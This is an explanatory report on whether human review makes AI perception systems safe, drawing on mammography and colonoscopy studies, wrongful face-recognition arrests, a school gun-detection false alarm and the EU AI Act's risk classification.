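The best evidence for having a person work with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

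A screening method that finds more cancers isn't necessarily safe, because it might also miss dangerous ones. The trial therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts below are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

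| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, but the data don't establish that AI support prevents them, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Under the trial's design, AI support counted as "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a 20% increase, and they did. Some reports presented the fall as a proven benefit, including AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

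The rise in the share of cancers found at screening may also overstate the benefit of AI. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest would be cancers that doctors will find later in the control group, which is a benefit of AI, or cancers that would never have caused harm, which is a drawback. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

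Even so, MASAI shows that people and a perception system can work well together, and several features of the trial help explain why. According to ecancer, the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The software's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, so they had measured its errors before anyone relied on it. The screening programme used the software's score to decide which mammograms most needed a second reader, but a radiologist still looked at every one. Wrong advice must also have been much rarer than in the experiments, where researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. The 82 interval cancers were known only because of the two-year follow-up.

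The trial had no group in which the software read alone, so it can't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught. It is also poor evidence for exemption, because researchers watched this system more closely than almost any other in medicine. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes Kristina Lång, who led the trial, as saying that clinics face "a rather low bar to get started", since they mainly have to connect the software to their existing systems. Lång has also called for continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes introduce AI, but a clinic could install the same software without monitoring it.

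### Deskilling

A reviewer must be able to do the task without the software, and regular use of the software might weaken that ability, an effect researchers call deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for it at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics began using software that marks possible growths, but only on some days.

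The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, some before it was introduced and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% after it. If the software caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in 6 of every 100 patients that they would previously have found.

That is far from certain, because the study was observational and compared two periods of about three months. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme partway through, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences probably remained. Zhou adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting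 the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Even with the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the clinics introduced it, so either the doctors had become less careful in general or the patients had changed.

A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For inexperienced doctors, this share was 31.9% before the software, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it. For experienced doctors, it stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout. Neither group's share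 differed significantly between the first and last phases, but some inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

The two findings may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of attention may fade once doctors stop using it. That would reassure a hospital that drops its software, but it would help much less where people are supposed to check a system they use every day, because they would be like the Polish doctors.

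### Explanations, scores and timing

Designers have tried to make reviewers less dependent on the software by changing how it presents its output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI suggestions, and then with suggestions and heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions by one category, which was small enough to be plausible.

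The experiment also varied when the advice appeared. When radiologists saw an altered suggestion before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they judged first, they changed a correct answer to match the suggestion in 33.9%. Delaying the advice therefore gave little protection by itself.

Heatmaps cut these rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. This is a large improvement, but the heatmap round came last, so familiarity with the images may have contributed. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), however, cites earlier studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Heatmaps may work better because a radiologist can quickly compare the coloured area with the image, whereas an explanation in words can sound convincing without giving the reader anything to check.

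Another suggestion, from Dratsch in the RSNA release, is to display how confident the software is. The product in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. Twelve radiologists who read 150 mammograms were more accurate overall with it than without it, according to RSNA, and took about the same time. But no one read the images with marks and without scores, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores caused the improvement. Scores also don't help with a cancer that the software fails to mark. The Nottingham readers' software displayed scores, and the readers still missed more of those cancers.

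Pesapane's team suggested that time pressure might make radiologists fall back on rules of thumb, which could explain some of the mistakes that remained with heatmaps. The experiment did not test this by giving some readers less time. Whatever the display shows, workload limits how long a person can spend on each alert. A guard who receives 600 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, including any time needed to look at another camera or speak to a colleague.

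Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained doctors, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

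### Oversight as a loophole

Green argues that requiring human oversight can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. Green examined 41 policies and policy documents on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from its advice, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight. Officials can easily get around the first by approving every output. The other two rely on people to notice when the algorithm is wrong, and Green concludes from the research that people usually can't.

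In Green's view, such rules make flawed tools look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion in sentencing. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change the sentence, and if it may, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough. Oversight rules can also shift the blame for a bad tool from the agency that bought it to the official who uses it but had no say in its design.

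The argument applies especially to perception-only systems. By definition, something else acts on their output, so an exemption based on "a person decides" would cover nearly all of them without anyone checking whether the person can decide well. The European Commission considers that human involvement doesn't change a system's class under the EU AI Act.

Green's critics can reply that well-designed review catches mistakes. Green cites one case that supports them, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. They may have succeeded because staff who handle such reports often have information that the software lacks. Pesapane's heatmaps and the MASAI trial are further evidence that the design of the work makes a difference.

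This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify the exemption. It shows that some reviewers are a real check, and someone has to find out which ones. Green's own proposal would require that. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after public review.

### Conditions for a real check

A reviewer first needs evidence from a source other than the software. When an officer compares a suspect's photograph with the top face match, finding a resemblance proves little, because the software selected the matched person for their resemblance. A record that places the matched person in another city would be independent evidence.

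Reviewers can also stay independent of the AI by judging separately. In a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, AI read mammograms as an independent second reader beside one radiologist. AuntMinnie reported that the pair did as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result for more than 2,100 written cases, where mixed groups of people and AI models diagnosed more accurately than either kind alone because their mistakes differed. Those cases had no scans to interpret, but in both settings combining two opinions helps most when neither has influenced the other.

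Pesapane's team recommends that radiologists write down their own impression before seeing the AI's. This won't prevent every wrong change of mind, since delayed advice still misled radiologists in the team's experiment. But it records each change, so a colleague can review the cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed.

Reviewers need enough time to look for independent evidence, not just glance at the output. An organisation that can't give every alert that much time could reserve careful review for alerts that might lead to an arrest or an operation, although reviewers would then see few of the cases the software missed.

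A reviewer has authority to disagree only if a rejection stops the action. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, police handcuffed a student even though school security staff had already cancelled the software's gun alert. Disagreeing must also be no riskier for the reviewer than approving. Sánchez observes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one. If an employer investigates only the rejections, staff will learn to approve everything.

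How often reviewers disagree with the system is a poor measure of how well they review. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, usually with worse results. A better test is to mix cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work and count both the mistakes they correct and the right answers they wrongly change.

Feedback on mistakes is the hardest condition for a reviewer to meet alone. At the interval-cancer rate in MASAI's AI group, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year would miss about eight cancers that appear within two years. Without a system that traces those women, the radiologist may never hear of them. Sánchez describes what can happen without such measurement. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated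 it independently. Researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could ignore any alert, but they saw one patient at a time and couldn't work out either figure. An organisation has to collect those results across patients, so relying on human review requires the same monitoring that an exemption could remove.

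## What harm has followed when people acted on the output?

Wrongful arrests are the best-documented harm from face recognition because people who were jailed sometimes sue, and their lawsuits make police records public. Most of these cases are undecided or were settled, so the fullest account of what officers did is often the plaintiff's complaint, which gives only one side.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card took thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, ran the photograph on a fake card through Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of pictures collected from the internet. As Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, the software pointed to someone who resembled Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother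 in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. West Fargo police gave the result to Fargo's detectives but did not think they had enough evidence to charge anyone themselves.

Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had also searched pictures from the banks' cameras, but it had not. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that someone who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. It is therefore unclear whether the software made a mistake. If the fraudsters had copied Lipps's picture from social media, matching the card to Lipps would have been correct, and an accuracy test would have counted it as a success. The mistake would have been to assume that the woman in the bank was the woman pictured on the card.

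Fargo police had no formal rules on face recognition at the time because they did not own such software, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. PPC Land reports that nobody from the department contacted Lipps before her arrest, and that a detective wrote in court papers that she seemed to match the suspect in face, body type and hairstyle. Lipps disputes the resemblance in her complaint, citing differences in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

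Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, gives the police department's own timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Fargo police send the case to the prosecutor |
| 1 July | The prosecutor charges Lipps and a judge issues a warrant |
| 14 July | Police in Tennessee arrest her |
| 20 October | Tennessee tells North Dakota that she has agreed to extradition |
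| 30 October | She enters jail in North Dakota |
| 5 December | The Fargo detective learns that she is there |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells the prosecutor about evidence that may clear her |
| 23 December | Police, prosecutor and judge agree to drop the charges |

Her complaint says she was in custody for six months, while MPR News and Sottile say more than five. Most accounts date her release to 24 December, which makes 163 days, 108 in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota.

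The face match may not explain all of the time she was held in Tennessee. Fargo police say Tennessee officers arrested her for a probation violation, and they can't tell whether that or the extradition caused the delay. Her complaint also mentions alleged probation violations that Tennessee had to resolve first. Her lawyers say they have seen an email that notified North Dakota officials of the arrest on the day it happened. The 55 days in North Dakota are easier to attribute to the match, because she was held there on the fraud charges and could not pay a $100,000 bond. For 36 of those days, the detective did not know she was in custody. The case collapsed within two weeks after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the crimes.

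Zibolski at first defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest. But they were reviewing a file that Fargo police had prepared, and the police had misunderstood which picture the software searched. Further reviewers could not correct that mistake unless one of them asked where the match came from.

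In March 2026 Zibolski acknowledged errors and banned the use of other police departments' face recognition. The prosecutor dropped the charges "without prejudice", so they could be filed again. Lipps sued the city and the detective in September (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She says she lost her home, car and belongings while in jail. No court has ruled on her claims.

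### Three arrests in Jacksonville

At least three wrongful arrests involve the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida. The most detailed record concerns Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for him in July, sets out the allegations against the officers.

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. The lead investigator circulated pictures of the suspect, and a sergeant at the sheriff's office ran them through face recognition. The sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features." That score measured how similar the faces were, not how likely Dillon was to be the man.

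The local police department's policy described such results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to make their own identification, but it did not specify what further evidence they needed.

The investigator telephoned Dillon, who denied ever being in Jacksonville Beach and said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager then viewed a lineup of six photographs. She had been too busy to follow what the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer and was "100%" sure that the man was Dillon.

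The manager's identification of Dillon largely repeated the software's match, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had chosen Dillon because his face resembled the suspect's. The other five photographs showed people who resembled Dillon, so he was probably the closest match to the man the manager remembered, guilty or not.

A small calculation shows how much value the lineup loses. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man for some unrelated reason, such as a car parked nearby, the witness has no reason to prefer his picture and picks him about one time in six. If software has selected him as a lookalike, the witness might pick him half the time. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

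$$\frac{P(\text{witness picks him} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{witness picks him} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

which is 0.60 / 0.17, or about 3.6, for the ordinary suspect and 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2, for the lookalike. A ratio of 1 would mean that the lineup provided no evidence.

The investigator also requested licence plate reader records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. That is weak evidence by itself, since the readers miss some cars and people sometimes drive borrowed ones. It is much harder to explain how Dillon could have been a regular customer at a restaurant 300 miles from his home. According to the complaint, the warrant application included the 93% match but omitted both facts and Dillon's denial.

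Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and kept him in jail overnight. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Good Morning America reports that it took him nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record.

Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in jail after facial recognition software rated him an 85% match with someone who sold a stolen car outside a Jacksonville supermarket in April 2025. He lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale, according to Lancaster's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Authorities held him for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports "more than 50 days", which appears to count only the time in Florida. Prosecutors dropped the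 charges in May 2026. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children, as Oladeji (2026) reports in *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*.

After relying too heavily on face recognition, a deputy arrested the third man, a father of two whom reporters call Nick, on charges of soliciting a child online. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the case cost him $45,000. The deputy was not added to the local prosecutors' "Brady list" of officers whose testimony may be unreliable. Prosecutors generally reserve the list for dishonesty or arrests, and nobody accuses the deputy of lying (Webster-Bass, 2026, *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*). That standard is reasonable for judging an officer's character, but it means the list does not record which officers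 have trusted a wrong match.

### What Detroit and a Kentucky judge required

Robert Williams's case in Detroit was the first such arrest to attract wide attention in the US. A man stole watches from a shop in 2018, and a search of a blurry still from the shop's camera returned Williams's expired driving licence photograph as only the ninth candidate. A detective put the photograph in a lineup for a security contractor, who had watched the video but not seen the theft, and the contractor chose Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

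Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, for $300,000 according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). The settlement was not a finding that the police broke the law, but it changed their rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a lineup. They also agreed to review earlier cases in which face recognition had led to a warrant. The rule on lineups matters most, because a lineup would have met a simple requirement for a second piece of evidence, allowing the arrests of both Williams and Dillon.

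In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a similar arrest. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He accuses the detective of relying solely on a face match. Meredith wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

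The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects US officials from lawsuits for damages unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith found "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling does not establish what he did, because a judge at this stage asks whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. It also comes from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges.

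The Kentucky ruling, as reported, leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Under that ruling, an officer who obtained a lineup like Dillon's could argue that the lineup corroborated the match. Detroit's rule addresses that argument.

Florence's policy already treated face recognition only as a source of leads, according to Osorio's complaint. So did the policy in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU of Minnesota says that the arrest of a man named Perryman broke the sheriff's own training rules, and that officers failed to notice the suspect was about five inches shorter and visibly heavier than he was. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers skipping the independent checks their departments required. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police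 face recognition. But the lawsuits describe the same behaviour in departments far apart, so it is hard to dismiss as one officer's lapse.

### How accurate software returns innocent people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. By 2025, the best failed to find the right person in about one in a thousand searches of 12 million police mugshots. NIST measured this at a threshold so strict that only 0.3% of searches for someone not in the collection returned anyone.

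These good results are compatible with every arrest described above, partly because picture quality varies. Mugshots are sharp, well lit and taken from the front. In 2020 William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, compared NIST's results for different kinds of picture. A leading algorithm missed 0.1% of people in mugshots and 9.3% in pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions. Algorithms have improved since then, but a phone photograph of a screen showing a shadowed, half-turned face is still much harder to match than a mugshot.

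Police also often search without a threshold, or minimum score. Suppose they run 1,000 searches and the offender is in the database in 600 of them. An algorithm that finds 99% of those offenders will put the right person first 594 times. With NIST's strict threshold, only about one of the other 400 searches will return anyone. Without a threshold, all 400 will put an innocent person first. About two in five of the top candidates will then be wrong, although the algorithm is the same.

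A large database makes close lookalikes more likely. If f is the chance that a random stranger scores above the threshold and N is the number of people in the database, the chance of at least one such stranger is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

provided that each stranger's score is independent of the others. If f is one in ten million, a database of 500,000 people has about a 5% chance of containing a lookalike. The Florida system in Dillon's complaint, called FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If each image showed a different person, the chance would be 98%. FACES uses algorithms from Idemia, a major supplier, and is among the oldest systems in US policing, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Long experience with a system evidently doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

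Error rates also vary between groups. NIST's main study of this, published in 2019, covered 189 algorithms. When comparing one photograph with another, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and East Asian faces as for white ones. In database searches, Black women had the highest rates of false matches, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups. A police force therefore can't infer from NIST's average how its own product will perform. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the UK police system, discussed earlier, searches at one setting for people who were not in the database produced false matches 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

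The arrests are poor evidence of the size of this effect. The first six people the ACLU complaint lists from 2019 onwards, including Williams, are all Black. Six cases are too few to measure a rate, and who was arrested also depended on whom the police were looking for and whose photographs they already had. Later cases, such as Lipps's, show that the problem isn't confined to one group.

Having a person check the match is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. The ACLU complaint cites simulated face recognition tasks in which professional examiners were wrong about 30% of the time. A detective who compares two pictures on a screen usually has less training than those examiners. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the detective may also be influenced by knowing that the software chose one of the pictures.

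### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, people spotted the software's mistake almost immediately, and armed police came anyway. The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches video from about 9,500 cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old named Taki Allen was waiting outside with friends after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. The Baltimore Banner gives the school system's timeline:

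| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Safety staff review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | Police arrive |

Under the school system's procedure, trained safety staff either validate an alert and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody acts. Principals and other staff receive alerts only for their information, according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert 11 minutes after it was cancelled.

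Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* quotes an interview in which Allen said that officers pointed a gun at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. The officers searched him and found no weapon. His grandfather told the Banner that Allen later began therapy and now avoids the benches where it happened.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month that Omnilert had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object, and not to the bag. The company had earlier said the alert was caused by the way light fell on the bag. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video, which made the later cancellation message easy to miss. Fifteen people had received the alert. School officials said they had trained administrators in person, but the investigators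 found no attendance records to confirm it.

Omnilert regretted the incident but said that the process "functioned as intended", because the software is meant to flag a possible threat and leave people to verify it. There is a good case for this reading, since the reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes and Allen would have noticed nothing if the principal had followed the procedure. If that were the whole explanation, better training would fix the problem and the detector would need no further attention.

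But the detector started the chain of events by flagging an unarmed boy, and the number of alerts it sends affects how well people can handle them. The county received thousands of alerts after it bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Staff therefore had to dismiss at least 99 alerts for each one they passed on. If someone overlooked the cancellation of one in every 1,000 false alerts, 5,000 false alerts would send police after five innocent people.

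The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and training twice a year. All three recommendations concern how alerts are delivered and handled after the detector produces them. Testing only Omnilert's image recognition would have revealed none of these problems, but retraining staff would not reduce the number of false alerts. The human-error and system-error explanations are both correct, so a full remedy has to address both.

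The finding on racial bias is less convincing. Allen is Black, and the report concluded that the software showed no bias because it analyzes moving objects and does not use race. The health-cost algorithm described earlier did not use race either, and it still selected too few sick Black patients. One alert can't establish bias or rule it out, so investigators would have to compare false alerts per student across racial groups to find out whether Omnilert flags unarmed Black students more often. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, and has also asked whether the principal would have reported a white student.

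### Rite Aid's watchlist

Shops can act on a face recognition match without a warrant. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition recklessly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The company had built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Many of the pictures were low-quality images from security cameras or phones. When the software matched a customer with the list, it alerted employees.

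The FTC's complaint describes thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers around the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in mostly white areas.

One picture on Rite Aid's list produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. No one person could have visited them all in that time, so a daily count of alerts per picture would have revealed the fault. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards.

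Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had used the technology in a limited number of shops and had stopped years earlier. It settled without a trial and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. The allegations are therefore unproven, but they carry more weight than a customer's account would because the agency that made them had access to the company's records. A customer could report an embarrassing stop but could not have discovered the 900 alerts.

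### What incident records leave out

The number of known wrongful arrests is not a reliable measure of risk, partly because the total itself is uncertain. The ACLU complaint counts 15 in the US. News4JAX (2026) reports "more than two dozen" since 2019 and attributes that figure to Dillon's lawyers. The complaint's account of known cases omits Osorio, Perryman and Nick, so 15 is almost certainly too low.

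Cases can also take years to become public. Maryland police had an Oklahoma woman arrested in June 2021, and the public heard about it in April 2026. A St. Louis arrest from August 2021 became public in January 2025. Until their cases become public, recent years will therefore look safer than they were.

Some cases may never become public. Someone whom police question and release has little reason to sue, and may never learn that software suggested their name. Someone who accepts a plea bargain may not learn it either. In an earlier Jacksonville case, Willie Allen Lynch maintained that FACES had wrongly identified him as the man who sold $50 worth of crack cocaine in 2015, but the court did not give him enough information about the search to challenge it. Whether or not he was guilty, no one outside the investigation could assess the match without the candidate list and the scores. Clearing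 an arrest from someone's record helps that person, but it also removes evidence that a researcher might have used.

The known cases show how the harm happens, but they can't establish how often. The greatest difficulty in estimating a rate is that police forces rarely publish how many searches they run. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a rate of one in 667 if police ran 10,000 searches, but about one in 67,000 if they ran a million. Either rate would be too low if most wrongful arrests remain hidden. Police forces also rarely publish how many searches lead to an arrest, or how many of those arrests end in a conviction.

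Databases of AI incidents have the same limits and some others. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* records the Kenwood case from three news reports. An automatic classifier has labelled it a failure of capability or robustness, with AI as the main cause. The entry's description covers the false alert and the police search but leaves out the cancellation. A tally of such labels would therefore include Kenwood as a technical failure, though a reader of the inspector general's report might classify it as a communication failure.

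### Evidence of benefit

Searches that help the police seldom lead to lawsuits, so the same records underestimate the benefits. Face recognition can even clear an innocent person. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022 that Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man, was charged with vehicular homicide after a crash in which he said he was the passenger. A passer-by whose name nobody knew had pulled him from the car. Conlyn's lawyer used Clearview to identify the passer-by from police video. The passer-by's account, which did not depend on the software, confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

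Face recognition may also have helped the investigation in the Lipps case. After discovering the mistake, Fargo police sent the surveillance photographs to a state centre with staff trained in face recognition, and the centre supplied other possible suspects. Zibolski also announced an arrest in the fraud case, though it isn't clear whether a face search led to it.

Evidence about crime rates is thin. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues studied 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020 in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024). They found that homicide and other serious violence fell in cities whose police adopted face recognition, relative to other cities. Their method compares changes over time, which removes fixed differences between cities. But a department that buys face recognition may also hire analysts or install cameras around the same time, and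 the study can't fully separate their effects. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that police are adopting AI so quickly that they have to rely on suppliers' promises.

London's figures are more informative than most because the police there publish both alerts and mistakes. Nearly everyone the Metropolitan Police's live system flags is on its watchlist. To measure the benefit, the force would also have to estimate how many of those people officers would have found without the system.

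## Does the EU AI Act catch perception that feeds decisions?

Most of the wrongful arrests and false alerts described so far happened in the US. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems into risk tiers, and the tier determines what a system's provider (the party that puts it on the market) and deployer (the party that uses it) must do.

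The Act has no exemption for systems that only perceive. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". A face match fits this definition because it can influence an arrest, even though an officer makes the arrest. The Act's list of example outputs doesn't include embeddings, but that list isn't complete, and a regulator would normally examine the whole system that uses the embedding.

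A system's risk tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and a final version may classify some systems differently.

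Two examples in the draft show that whether a system acts has little effect on how it is classified. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate is high-risk, even if it only displays the result to the wearer. Software that finds and neutralises hackers' attacks on critical infrastructure in real time, without waiting for anyone, is outside the high-risk infrastructure category because it serves only cybersecurity.

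A provider can't lower a system's risk tier by requiring a person to approve each output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Banned, high-risk and unlisted uses

The Act bans some uses of AI perception. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or movements, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data, meaning measurements of someone's body or behaviour, to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Police may use live face recognition in public places only to look for missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in certain serious crimes, or to prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack. If the Metropolitan Police's cameras in Croydon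 were in the EU, each use would have to fit one of those purposes.

Other perception is high-risk, which means it is legal if the provider and deployer meet certain duties. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, test accuracy and monitor the system after selling it. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it affects the safety of a regulated product.

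Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A use that isn't listed is not high-risk by this route, however much harm it could do. One listed use is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. The draft's example is identifying a suspected burglar from a private security camera. The category also covers private companies, so a chain that compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist, as Rite Aid did, would probably be the deployer of a high-risk system.

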